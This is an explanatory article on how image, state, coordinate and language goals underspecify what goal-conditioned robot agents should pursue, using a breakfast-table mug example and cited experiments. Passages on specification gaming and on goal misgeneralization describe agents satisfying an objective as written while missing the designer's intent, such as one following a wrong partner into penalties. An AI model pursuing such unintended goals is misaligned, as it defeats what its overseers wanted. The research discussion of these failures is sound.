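# How goals given as images, states or language leave open what an agent should pursue

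## What a goal specification says and what it leaves open

A goal-conditioned agent is a robot or program that people can give many different goals without retraining it. It receives observations and a goal specification, which is an input that describes what it should achieve. This input may be a photograph of the finished scene, a list of numbers describing that scene, a set of coordinates or a sentence. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea of one learner pursuing many goals to work by Kaelbling in 1993. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues replaced the earlier collections of single-goal learners with one neural network that takes the goal as an input and can handle goals that were not in its training. Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and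 error from rewards.

No image, state description or sentence fully specifies what the person giving the goal wants. A photograph records far more detail than anyone wants reproduced, and a sentence leaves out most of the outcomes the speaker would object to. Training determines how a learned agent interprets the goal, sometimes in a way nobody chose.

### The policy and its input

A goal-conditioned policy is the learned rule that picks the agent's actions. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) writes it in the usual way as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal specification is g. The same network behaves differently when g changes. A physical robot never has access to the full state s, so in practice the policy works from camera images and other sensor readings.

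Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and turns camera images and an instruction into actions. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), the instruction specifies the goal state implicitly, and the task is complete when the world matches the instruction's intent. People do use these systems this way, but the robot receives only the images and the instruction, not the intent behind it.

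Often g is only a subgoal, a step toward a larger goal. *AnySlot* (2026) describes a system for placing objects in the correct one of several slots. An image generator draws a blue sphere at the slot the instruction specifies, and a VLA then steers the arm using camera views that include the sphere. Other systems generate a picture of how the whole scene should look next, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives SuSIE as an example. Some policies accept goals in several formats. The navigation model in *ABot-N1* (2026) accepts goals ranging from metric coordinates to loose descriptions of a place.

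Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, give the most useful sorting of the formats. They propose a standard task for robots, bringing a physical environment into a specified state, and distinguish five ways of specifying that state:

- A geometric goal gives positions, anywhere from one object's centre of mass to the full pose of every object.
- An image goal is a picture of the finished scene.
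- A language goal is a description, such as a request to move the chair to the right of the sofa.
- An experience goal lets the robot spend time in the finished environment beforehand, and later asks it to restore what it found.
- A predicate goal is a set of logical conditions, such as on(plate1, table1).

Batra and colleagues warn that language typically underspecifies a goal, and that an image can too, because an object outside the frame could be anywhere outside it. Predicates don't fully solve this, because someone still has to write the function that decides whether "on" holds, and no simple geometric rule covers both a cup on a table and a clock on a wall. Batra and colleagues accept that evaluating such a predicate may require a trained neural network.

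### Success sets and readings

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives every goal g a test f_g that returns 1 for states that achieve the goal and 0 for all others. The states that pass, called the success set, can number one or many. If a state is a point (x, y) and the goal fixes only x, every point on a vertical line succeeds. Planning research gets the same effect by writing goals as lists of facts. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) counts any state that contains all the goal's facts as a goal state, whatever else is true in it.

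Continuous positions never match exactly, so a robot's test for success needs a tolerance. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* defines success as d(φ(s), g) ≤ ε, where φ picks out the part of the state s that is relevant to the goal g, d measures distance and ε is the tolerance. What counts as success depends on φ, d and ε as much as on g, but g does not specify them.

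In Batra and colleagues' formalization, the designer starts with a set S* of acceptable final states, and a function turns S* and the starting state into the specification g. The function need not be one-to-one, so two different sets may produce the same g. In that case, g alone is not enough to determine which set the designer had in mind.

A *reading* of a specification is one success set compatible with it. *Underspecification* means that the specification has several readings that the giver would treat differently. *Overspecification* means that it includes details the giver doesn't care about. The *intended feature* is the property the giver does care about. *Grounding* is the link between the specification and the objects and features it refers to in the current scene. An agent may interpret "beside" correctly and still fail at grounding by attaching "red mug" to the wrong object.

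### The mug and the bowl

A table holds a red mug, a blue mug and a bowl, and someone laying breakfast gives a robot the subgoal "red mug beside the bowl". She would accept either side of the bowl and any direction of the handle, but she wants the red mug upright and the bowl and blue mug left where they are. The photograph, the state vector and the coordinates all come from yesterday, when the red mug was to the left of the bowl and the blue mug was at the back of the table. Today the bowl is in the same place, but the blue mug is at the front, closer to the bowl than the red mug is.

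| Format | What the robot receives | One reading | Another reading | How the outcomes differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Yesterday's scene from one camera | The red mug stands beside the bowl | A mug of any colour stands beside the bowl | Under the second, the robot may bring the blue mug, which is closer |
| State vector | Position and orientation of all three objects | Only the red mug's values count | Every value counts | Under the second, the robot also carries the blue mug to the back of the table |
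| Coordinates | A target point for the red mug's centre | The mug stands upright at the point | The mug's centre is near the point, in any orientation | Under the second, the mug may end up lying on its side |
| Sentence | "Red mug beside the bowl" | The mug goes to the bowl | The two end up side by side | Under the second, the robot may move the bowl to the mug |

Every reading here passes a fair test of compatibility. Yesterday's scene counts as a success under both readings of the photograph and both readings of the vector, and the sentence is true of the final scene whichever object moved.

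The vector allows many readings, even though it looks like the most exact of the four. Three rigid objects need six numbers each, three for position and three for orientation, which makes 18. If each number may or may not count, there are 2^18 combinations, or 262,144, before anyone has chosen a tolerance or weighted one number against another. An overspecified goal therefore becomes underspecified once the agent has to allow that some details don't matter and has no indication which. The coordinates avoid most of this ambiguity by leaving out the other objects, but if someone had moved the bowl overnight, the point would no longer be beside it, and the robot could follow the specification perfectly and still fail.

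Batra and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for surplus detail in the experience format, which is to let the robot also see environments that are *not* in the goal state so that it can work out which attributes matter. They handle side effects in the evaluation, where a robot gets no credit if it fails a "do no harm" test. In its simplest form, the test checks that objects outside the task have not moved. The goal specification need not mention this condition. They also advise against publishing every threshold, since working out the goal state from the specification is part of what they want to measure, so a gap in the specification is not always a mistake.

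### Intended, specified and pursued

Ordinary talk of "the agent's goal" does not distinguish between the goal the person intended, the goal she specified and the goal the agent pursues. Rudner and Toner (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, using the example of a robot moving a mug. Their *ideal* specification is what the designer wants: the mug in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. The *design* specification is the formula used to represent this goal during training, perhaps one that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness and bad placement. The *revealed* specification is what the system does in use.

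The scheme needs two adjustments for goal-conditioned agents. The first is needed because such an agent has a training objective and also receives a new g each time someone uses it. Colas and colleagues accordingly define a goal as a pair: an embedding, which is a compact code for the goal, and a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards it. They add that the achievement function and the policy both give the embedding its meaning. These two meanings can differ. For example, the function may register success only when the agent fetches the red mug, while the policy has learned to fetch whichever mug is nearer.

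The other adjustment is to the word "revealed", which is too strong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as doing that task well, and notes that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. If the red mug was the nearer one on ten mornings in a row, ten successes fit "fetch the red mug" and "fetch the nearest mug" equally well. The definition also doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. To tell which goal an agent pursues, we need to know what it would do when the possible goals call for different actions, and a record of successes may contain no such case.

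### Hindsight relabelling

One widespread training method affects which details an agent learns to treat as wanted. When reward comes only on success, an agent that starts out acting at random may never receive any. Andrychowicz and colleagues solved this by reusing failures. Their algorithm takes the state the agent reached, finds a goal which that state satisfies, and stores the episode again with that goal in place of the original. If goals are full states, every detail of the reached state becomes part of the goal. Suppose the arm drops the red mug in the middle of the table and knocks the blue one over. The relabelled episode then trains the agent to get the red mug to the middle *and* the blue mug onto its side. If goals specify only the red mug's position, the relabelled goal doesn't include the blue mug. In their robot experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues used this narrower kind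 of goal, the position of one object within a fixed tolerance.

The method works well enough that *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes it as often used in training from fixed datasets. In the original toy problem, where the agent flips the bits of a string to match a target, a standard algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. *GCHR* (2025) allows any later state in the episode to serve as the goal, not just the last one. For image goals, *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a system that cuts robot recordings into short windows and uses the last frame of each as the goal image. This needs no human labelling, so nobody marks which parts of the frame matter.

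Ståhlberg and Geffner measured how surplus detail in relabelled goals affects learning, using 1,500 planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Agents solved 51.0% of the problems when the relabelled goals were full states, 82.4% when they kept only the parts of the original goal that the agent had achieved, and 78.6% when they had the same structure but involved other objects. Irrelevant facts therefore made learning harder, but the results don't show that the agents came to pursue those facts. Testing that would take a different experiment. Narrow goals caused another difficulty in a problem about making sandwiches for children, some of whom cannot eat gluten. Agents ran out of gluten-free ingredients, and relabelling still counted the episode as a success because they had fed some of the children, so the training data didn't teach them to avoid this dead end.

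### Ambiguity, inability and a wrong reward

An ambiguous specification is only one possible reason a robot leaves the table in the wrong state. The robot may be unable to do the task, or the reward it trained on may be wrong. Suppose the reward rises as the red mug gets closer to the centre of the bowl. The reward is then highest when the mug is *in* the bowl, and a capable robot will learn to put it there. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the objective as written without producing the result its designer wanted.

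*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes specification gaming, where the specification is incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, which can arise where it is underspecified. In the underspecified case, several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. The paper uses "specification" to mean the reward and the training data rather than the input g, but the distinction also applies to g.

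In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it did not know in advance. During training, it learned to follow a partner that always visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it could no longer navigate properly and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, though the penalties were among its observations. The reward had only ever favoured the correct order, but visiting the spheres in order and following the partner had required the same behaviour throughout training.

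The same checks work for the breakfast table. If the reward function gives full reward to the bad final state, the reward function is wrong. If it gives that state a low reward, and the robot succeeds once the request can only be read as intended, ambiguity is the more likely explanation. The hard cases involve perception. A robot that never had to tell red from blue in training may have no usable representation of colour, so both inability and ambiguity could explain why it chose the blue mug. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little prompting or fine-tuning is enough to make it do the task well. By that criterion, a robot that picks the right mug after a few corrections already had the ability.

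## Goals given as state values or coordinates

A complete state vector usually covers the robot as well as the objects, including the position of its gripper and the speeds of its joints. At the breakfast table, an agent that has to match every entry would put the bowl and the blue mug back where they stood yesterday. It would also move the gripper to where it was when someone recorded the goal, even though the person laying breakfast has no preference about the gripper.

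*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) measured how training on full-state goals affects success in OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which agents learn from recordings instead of by trial and error. In its manipulation tasks, a robot arm rearranges cubes and other objects, and an attempt succeeds if the objects end up as they should, whatever the arm is doing. Averaged over five learning algorithms, agents trained on full-state goals succeeded in 24.5% of attempts, while agents trained only on the state entries the benchmark checks succeeded in 60.6%. In simple mazes, where the benchmark checks every entry in the state, the success rates were almost equal, at 47.2% and 47.6%. The extra entries are therefore the likely cause of the gap in the manipulation tasks.

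They also trained a model to estimate how many steps an agent still needs to reach its goal, and ran it on a successful attempt to place a cube. When the goal was a full state, the estimate stayed near its maximum throughout, even as the cube reached its target position, because the arm's pose, the gripper, the velocities and the cube's orientation still differed from the goal.

### Choosing how much each entry counts

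Suppose the state lists the positions of the gripper, the red mug and the bowl, in metres along one edge of the table, and the goal is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). In state A, the mug is 0.1 m from its target and the gripper and bowl are at theirs. In state B, the mug and bowl are at their targets but the gripper is off by 0.3 m. Someone setting the table for breakfast would prefer B, because the gripper's position doesn't matter to them.

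Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, use a reward that can express this preference:

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the current state, μ is the target vector and Σ is a covariance matrix, whose inverse Σ⁻¹ determines how heavily each deviation counts. The highest possible reward is 0. If every entry has a weight of 1, state A scores −½ × 0.1² = −0.005 and state B scores −½ × 0.3² = −0.045, so A scores higher despite its misplaced mug. If only the mug has any weight, A still scores −0.005 but B scores 0, so B scores higher.

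Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on the units. If the state also included the direction of the mug's handle, recording that angle in degrees instead of radians would multiply its penalty by more than 3,000.

The formula comes from treating the goal as a probability distribution over states and rewarding the agent for reaching likely ones. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the logarithm of the likelihood is the expression above plus a constant. An ordinary goal state corresponds to a distribution concentrated at a single point. Ignoring an entry corresponds to making all its values equally likely. Nasiriany and colleagues point out that goal distributions can represent any reward that depends on the state, since for any r(s) there is a distribution proportional to e^r(s). But a designer has to pick a family of distributions, which rules out some goals. A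 single Gaussian, for example, can only penalise squared deviations from one centre.

### Beside the bowl, wherever the bowl is

The numbers on the diagonal of Σ⁻¹ each weight one entry, and the off-diagonal numbers link pairs of entries. Give the mug's position m and the bowl's position b a weight of 1 each, put −1 in the two cells that link them, and give the gripper no weight. Multiplying out the formula then gives r = −½ (m − b − 0.3)², in which only the gap between the mug and the bowl matters. (Strictly speaking, this is a limiting case, where the distribution is nearly flat over where the pair stands and narrow over the gap.)

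| State | Gripper, mug, bowl | Equal weights | Mug only | Mug relative to bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mug off by 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| B: gripper off by 0.3 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | −0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| C: mug and bowl both moved by 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| D: only the bowl moved by 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |

State D gets a perfect score when only the mug is weighted, even though the mug is 0.7 m from the bowl. Under equal weights, state C gets the worst score in the table, although the mug is exactly the right distance from the bowl. On their project page, Nasiriany and colleagues demonstrate a similar task in which a simulated robot has to place a red block in a sliding tray, wherever the tray and the other blocks are.

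The breakfast request allows the mug on either side of the bowl, which a single Gaussian cannot express. If half the examples had the mug on the left and half on the right, the fitted Gaussian would have an average gap of zero and give the highest reward to a mug *in* the bowl. A mixture of several Gaussians avoids this. Nasiriany and colleagues tested a mixture of four on a task where an object could go to any of four locations.

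### Fitting the weights to examples

Because few people could fill in a covariance matrix by hand, Nasiriany and colleagues collect 30 to 50 examples of successful final states and choose the μ and Σ that make those examples most probable. The more a state entry varies across the examples, the less weight it gets. In one test, a simulated arm had to move a red block into a box and ignore three other blocks. It got about as close to the target as an agent trained on the true reward. An earlier method, which trains a classifier to recognise successful states, often failed to learn from so few examples.

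The entries that vary across the examples aren't always the ones the person is indifferent to. If the bowl stood in the same place in all 30 examples, the examples fit "beside the bowl" and "at 0.8" equally well, and the bowl's position gets a high weight. If the arm always let go of the mug and stopped there, the fit links the gripper's position to the mug's. Whoever collects the examples therefore needs to know which entries to vary.

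The same approach can produce subgoals. For an agent that has to place four blocks one at a time, Nasiriany and colleagues collected pairs of states for each block: an intermediate state with that block in place, and the final arrangement. They fitted a joint Gaussian to the pairs. Given a new final arrangement, the Gaussian yields a subgoal that specifies the current block's position tightly and the others' loosely. This agent learned much faster than one that aimed directly at the final state, though that agent had no such pairs.

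### Masks and hand-designed goal spaces

The simplest weights form a goal mask, a list with a 1 for each entry that counts and a 0 for each that doesn't. Vélez García and colleagues define the success set as all states that match the target, within a tolerance, on the entries marked 1. Eppe, Magg and Wermter (2018), in *Curriculum goal masking for continuous deep reinforcement learning*, got the same effect by replacing each goal entry that doesn't count with its current value, so that it is treated as already achieved.

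Eppe and colleagues used masks to make goals easier during training. For example, if the mask hides the target's height, a robot learning to pick up a block and hold it in the air only has to get it to the right horizontal position. The typical run learned this task in about 20 rounds of training with masks but never learned it without them, even with hindsight relabelling. The designers did care about the height, so a 0 in a mask doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden value is unimportant to them.

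When a mask leaves some entries of a goal open, the agent's behaviour still gives them a value. *InterPrior* (Xu, Schulter and colleagues, 2026) controls a simulated humanoid with goals that can specify any combination of parts of its body, an object and the contacts between them. The policy receives a mask that marks which entries the user has supplied. It learned from a large collection of human movements and was also trained to reconstruct the missing entries from context. If the user specifies only where a chair should go, what the policy learned in training determines how the humanoid holds it.

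A designer can also choose the relevant entries of the state before training and build the goal space from only those. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a selection function, and Andrychowicz and colleagues do it by using object positions as goals. Nasiriany and colleagues object that designing such goal spaces takes manual effort and insight, and that the relevant numbers are hard to pick out in an image, where comparing goals by distance also causes problems.

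Vélez García and colleagues make the mask an input, so one trained model can pursue a cube's position at one moment and the gripper's position at the next. They trained it on randomly chosen masks, so they didn't need to decide in advance which entries were relevant. The model succeeded in 55.0% of attempts at the manipulation tasks, not far below the 60.6% for agents trained on the right entries from the start. At test time, however, it received the benchmark's mask, so someone still had to choose the relevant entries.

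This flexibility reduces performance in some tasks. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, training on random masks lowered success from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another. Goals that specified both a cube's position and its orientation also remained difficult.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to choose which parts of the state matter. A robot learns from demonstrations how a person wants it to carry a coffee mug past a laptop and a human, in a state with 19 entries. The language model reads the person's instruction and marks the relevant entries. When instructions were clear, it marked every relevant entry, but about 21% of the entries it marked were irrelevant. That share rose to about 47% when instructions were ambiguous, such as "Stay away". Deleting all unmarked entries worked poorly when the marks contained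 these errors. Hwang and colleagues got better results by keeping the unmarked entries and adding a penalty when noise in them changed the learned reward. This reduces the harm from wrong marks, but the language model still decides which entries are relevant.

### A place, or the object at that place

Coordinates are also ambiguous because a number can stand for a place or for the object that is there now. Suppose the person sees the bowl at 0.5, adds 0.3 and sends the robot 0.8 as the target for the mug. Before the robot starts, someone slides the bowl to 0.1. If the person meant the place, the robot should still put the mug at 0.8, which produces state D in the table. If she meant "beside the bowl", the target should now be 0.4, which produces state C. The robot receives 0.8 in both cases, and if the bowl never moved during training, both readings earned the same rewards.

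The problem also arises when a robot picks something up. If a robot is told to grasp the object at position 0.6 and the mug there is then moved, it could reach for the empty spot or follow the mug. Some trained policies return to an object's old position even when the instruction names the object.

Every coordinate is relative to some frame of reference, and the choice of frame can affect whether a target moves when an object or the robot does. Xu and colleagues measure positions relative to the humanoid's body, so the numbers change as it walks. A target measured from the bowl would move with the bowl, as "beside the bowl" requires. Nasiriany and colleagues note that packing likewise depends on where the items are relative to the box. But a robot can use a target measured from the bowl only if it can find the bowl, which is the grounding problem that coordinates seemed to avoid. The bowl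 would also be the wrong reference point for a mug that has to stay under the spout of a coffee machine. A designer can test which interpretation an agent has learned by moving the reference object after giving the goal and seeing where the agent goes.

### Learning which details to drop

In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) propose a way to learn a representation of the goal instead of choosing its entries by hand. They require the representation to be *sufficient*, meaning it contains enough information for an agent to reach the goal optimally. They also require it to be *invariant to noise*, meaning it stays the same when only irrelevant noise in the observation changes.

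Park and colleagues propose representing a goal g by its temporal distance from every possible state. The representation is a function that maps each state s to the distance d*(s, g), which in a deterministic world is the smallest number of steps from s to g. They prove that it meets both requirements. It is sufficient because an agent that knows the distance from every state can choose the action that brings it closest to the goal. It is invariant to noise because two observations of the same underlying state are equally far from every other state.

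A continuous world has infinitely many states, so Park and colleagues can't list the distance from each one to the goal. Instead, they train a network to approximate a transformed version of the distance as ψ(s)ᵀφ(g), the inner product of one vector computed from the state and another computed from the goal. The policy then receives φ(g) as its goal. On 13 OGBench tasks with state-vector goals, this raised average success over the raw goal from 34% to 41% with one learning algorithm, from 33% to 39% with a second, and from 20% to 23% with a third. The method was also more robust to noise added to the goals at test time. With image goals, it was best or tied for best on five of seven tasks but scored zero on two visual puzzles, where the raw goal image reached 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues attribute these failures to processing the goal image separately from the current one. The raw-image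 agent also dropped to zero when they made it process the two images separately.

A noise-invariant representation can still keep details the giver is indifferent to. Suppose two goal states, g₁ and g₂, differ only in where the gripper is. The distance from g₁ to itself is 0, but the distance from g₁ to g₂ is at least 1 because the robot has to move the gripper, so the two goals have different representations. The same argument applies to any two distinct underlying states, so the ideal representation keeps the whole state and discards only the noise. Park and colleagues define success as reaching that exact underlying state, which makes the gripper and every bystander object relevant.

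An experiment with the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button switches its own light and its neighbours', supports this interpretation. Park and colleagues note that the representation is one-to-one in this puzzle, so it discards no information, but it still made learning much faster. The benefit here came from presenting the same information in a more useful form.

The learned version may lose some detail, because it usually has to fit the goal into 256 numbers. The details most at risk are probably those that barely affect temporal distance, which measures how long a difference takes to correct. These may not be the details that matter least to the person who gave the goal. For example, a mug hanging a few centimetres over the table's edge can be moved to safety in a step or two, while a mug at the wrong end of the table takes many steps to put back. The person laying breakfast would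 worry more about the first mug.

### A target pose in place of a finished scene

Whoever gives the goal can also leave out the irrelevant entries. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz, 2026) uses simulated robots that perceive a scene as a point cloud, a set of 3D points like those from a laser scanner. One network compresses each scan into a code, and a second predicts how actions will change the code. Normally, the planner also needs a scan of the finished scene, and it searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to that scan's code. Oberweger and colleagues trained an additional module that instead produces the goal code from a target pose and the code of the current scene.

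In the cube task, the target is the cube's position, given as three numbers. It omits the cube's orientation because a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn. It also omits the arm's pose. With the better of the two end-to-end models, planning towards this target succeeded in 83.2% of attempts, compared with 84.2% when the target was a full scan of the finished scene. Random actions succeeded in 46%, so the task is fairly forgiving. In a harder test, the target positions were up to 32 cm above the table, although every goal in the training data was on the table. The median error was 0.68 cm with the target position and 0.67 cm with a scan of the simulated finished scene.

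The target doesn't specify an arm pose, but the planner compares whole codes, and the code of a real scene always reflects some arm pose. The module therefore has to fill one in, using the current scene. When Oberweger and colleagues withheld the current scene's code from one version of the module, success fell from 82.4% to 72.0%. They attribute this to the module averaging over all the arm poses that occur with that cube position in the data, which may produce a code that doesn't match any real scene. Withholding the current scene's code made little difference in tasks where the target specified everything that could move.

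A position also doesn't specify whether the gripper is still holding the cube. At table height, the goals from the module and the scan differed in this respect, and planning with the module was less accurate there. The difference matters to someone waiting for breakfast, who needs the robot to let go of the mug after placing it beside the bowl.

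## Goals given as images

A photograph is an easy way to give a robot a goal, because nobody has to list the objects or measure their positions, and it can show something that has no convenient name. But a photograph of yesterday's breakfast table also records the robot arm's pose, the morning light and the blue mug at the back, none of which the person laying breakfast wants reproduced. Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* that goal images give precise spatial detail but are often over-specified. A recording of the goal also contains the sensor's noise. Oberweger and colleagues found that when the sensor was noisier than in training, planning held up better when the goal was a target pose than when it was a scan of the finished scene.

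The same photograph leaves out things the person does care about, such as whether the mug is clean inside or whether a spoon is lying behind the bowl. It also doesn't show why she wants the objects arranged this way. If the mug has to be within reach of whoever eats from the bowl, it should move when the bowl moves. If she only wants it away from the table's edge, many other places would do.

### From a picture to an objective

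The simplest way to score a robot's progress towards a goal photograph is to compare its current camera image with the photograph pixel by pixel. This works badly because two similar arrangements of objects can produce very different pixels. If a mug is 10 cm from its target position, it doesn't overlap with that position in the image, so moving it 2 cm closer barely changes the score.

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, compared compact codes instead. Their method, known as RIG, is an early version of an approach that many systems still use:

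1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current camera image into a list of numbers z.
2. The same encoder turns the goal image into a list z_g.
3. The distance between the lists, usually squared as ‖z − z_g‖², measures how far the robot is from the goal.
4. The robot chooses actions that make this distance smaller.

RIG's encoder is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild the images from them. Nair and colleagues trained it on images collected while the robot moved at random (10,000 for most tasks). The agent then practised reaching "imagined goals" sampled from the space of codes, with the negative distance as its reward, so nobody had to supply practice goals or write a reward for each task. On a physical arm, RIG pushed a puck to within 4.5 cm of its target on average over 15 attempts. An agent that used hindsight relabelling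 and compared raw pixels averaged 14.9 cm. RIG also handled scenes containing zero, one or two pucks, which would be awkward to describe with a state vector of fixed length.

Nair and colleagues also tried weighting the numbers in the code, much as covariance weighting does for state values, but the unweighted distance worked better. Weighting the numbers equally does not weight the objects in the scene equally, because an object's influence on the distance depends on how much the code changes when the object moves. RIG's tests were unlikely to expose any resulting problem, because they counted the arm's distance from its goal position along with the objects' distances from theirs.

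Many newer systems use the distance for planning, as Oberweger and colleagues do with point clouds. A network called a world model predicts the code that each candidate action sequence would lead to, and the planner looks for the one that ends closest to the goal's code. As Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, point out, nothing except this distance ranks the candidates. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, write it as

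c(z, z_g) = (1/ND) Σᵢ Σⱼ (z_ij − z_g,ij)²

Here i runs over the N = 256 patches of the image and j over the D = 1,280 numbers that describe each patch. All 327,680 squared differences count equally, whether a patch shows the mug, the gripper or bare table. So in practice the robot pursues whatever changes the code most.

### When the arm outweighs the object

Suppose an encoder reduces the breakfast scene to two numbers, 0.6 times the gripper's position in centimetres and 0.2 times the red mug's. In outcome A, the mug matches the photograph and the gripper is 5 cm off, so the squared distance is (0.6 × 5)² = 9. In outcome B, the gripper matches the photograph and the mug is 10 cm off, so the squared distance is (0.2 × 10)² = 4. The planner chooses B, and would still choose it if the mug were 14 cm off.

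A perfect match would score 0 and beat both, so the mug is still part of the objective. The weights matter when the planner doesn't find a perfect match. That is likely when it looks only a short way ahead, because moving the arm straight to its final pose takes less work than getting the mug first.

Dividing the second number in this example's code by 0.2 recovers the mug's position exactly. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish what someone can read out of a code from what affects distances in it. These can differ because a readout can multiply a faint signal by a large number, while a fixed distance uses the signal at its existing size. They define a coordinate's *metric leverage* as its average contribution to the squared distance between two independently chosen codes, and show that this equals twice the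 coordinate's variance. If the positions of the gripper and the mug vary equally in the recordings, the gripper's leverage is 0.6²/0.2² = 9 times the mug's. Hu and colleagues also prove that a code can allow perfect linear recovery of the state while the correlation between distances in the code and distances in the state is arbitrarily close to zero.

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found a strong imbalance of this kind in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The planner they tested encodes images with DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. They positioned the arm and the object independently in 30 arrangements per task and measured how much each affected the distance. In all nine tasks that involve moving an object, shifting only the hand by 5 cm added 2.6 to 14 times as much distance as leaving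 only the object off target by the full margin allowed for success. In real pairs of start and goal images, the patches showing the robot filled about half the image but accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared feature distance.

Sakib and colleagues then ran the planner on six of the object tasks, with 12 episodes each. They let it predict outcomes with an exact copy of the simulator, so prediction errors couldn't cause failures. It solved none of the 72 episodes. It also solved none with a second cost function, which uses the same features to estimate the time remaining until the goal. Yet a linear readout of those features located the object with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the margin for success. The features therefore contained the object's position precisely enough, but neither cost function gave it enough weight. The original planner almost always succeeded at reaching past a wall,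 a task in which only the arm's position counts.

The planner did much better with a nearer target. When Sakib and colleagues replaced the final goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a recording of the task, the planner solved 65 of the 72 episodes using the same distance and search. This is an upper bound, because the frames came from a demonstration of the same episode being tested. The result also shows that an agent can succeed without its success telling us much about what it pursues. The distance still gave most weight to the arm, but by copying the arm's recorded movement in small steps, the planner moved the object as well.

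The practical method, Graph Anchors, finds nearby target frames in the world model's training recordings. In Push-T, a simulated task in which a small disk (the agent) pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, the method raised the success rate from 5% to 71% for goals 150 steps away.

### The weighting depends on the encoder and the scene

The arm doesn't always count for more than the object it moves. On Push-T, Sakib and colleagues used LeWorldModel, a world model that learns its encoder from the task's own images instead of using a pretrained one. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) re-rendered 4,000 Push-T scenes with one thing changed in each. Moving the block by one pixel shifted LeWorldModel's encoding by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.28 for the agent. The block therefore counts about three times as much per pixel as the agent, or roughly nine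 times as much once the planner squares the distance.

This seems to conflict with Sakib and colleagues' explanation for LeWorldModel's failures on distant Push-T goals, which is that the moving agent dominates the changes in the image. Their evidence is that the distance correctly ranked the block's progress only 54% of the time, but this could have other causes. The one-pixel measurement is more direct but covers only small shifts, so the agent could still dominate the changes over a whole episode if it travels much farther than the block.

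The two cases differ in both encoder and scene. The Meta-World arm fills about half the picture, while the Push-T agent is a small disk. Hu and colleagues compared encoders on the same tasks by measuring how well distances between codes rank-correlate with distances between the task-relevant states. On Push-T, the correlation was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for DINO-WM, which uses DINOv2 features. In a maze task the two were about equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. (The figure of 0.13 doesn't contradict the block's strong effect in the one-pixel test, because it comes from pairs of frames that may be far apart.)

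Distances between DINOv2 features tracked the task state fairly well on Push-T, but in Meta-World the arm dominated them. Even a good encoder can weight the parts of a scene differently from one setting to another, so a designer has to measure the weighting in the scene where the robot will work, by moving one thing at a time and recording how far the encoding shifts.

### Policies that receive the photograph directly

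Some systems give the policy both the goal image and the current camera view, instead of computing a distance between them. The policy learns from demonstrations which actions suit which goals. Training, rather than a formula that someone could inspect, determines how much each part of the goal image matters.

Bui and colleagues compared a policy that receives a goal photograph with one that receives two points marked on the camera image and a label naming the type of push. In displacement tasks, the first point marks the block to push and the second marks its destination. In grouping tasks, the points mark two blocks to bring together. Both policies learned from human demonstrations on a physical arm. A person made each goal photograph for the tests by doing the task with the robot and photographing the result.

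| Task | Blocks in the scene | Trials per policy | Success with two points | Success with goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 1 | 20 | 85% | 60% |
| Displacement | 3 | 10 | 70% | 40% |
| Displacement | 5 | 10 | 50% | 30% |
| Grouping | 2 | 20 | 70% | 60% |
| Grouping | 3 | 10 | 70% | 40% |
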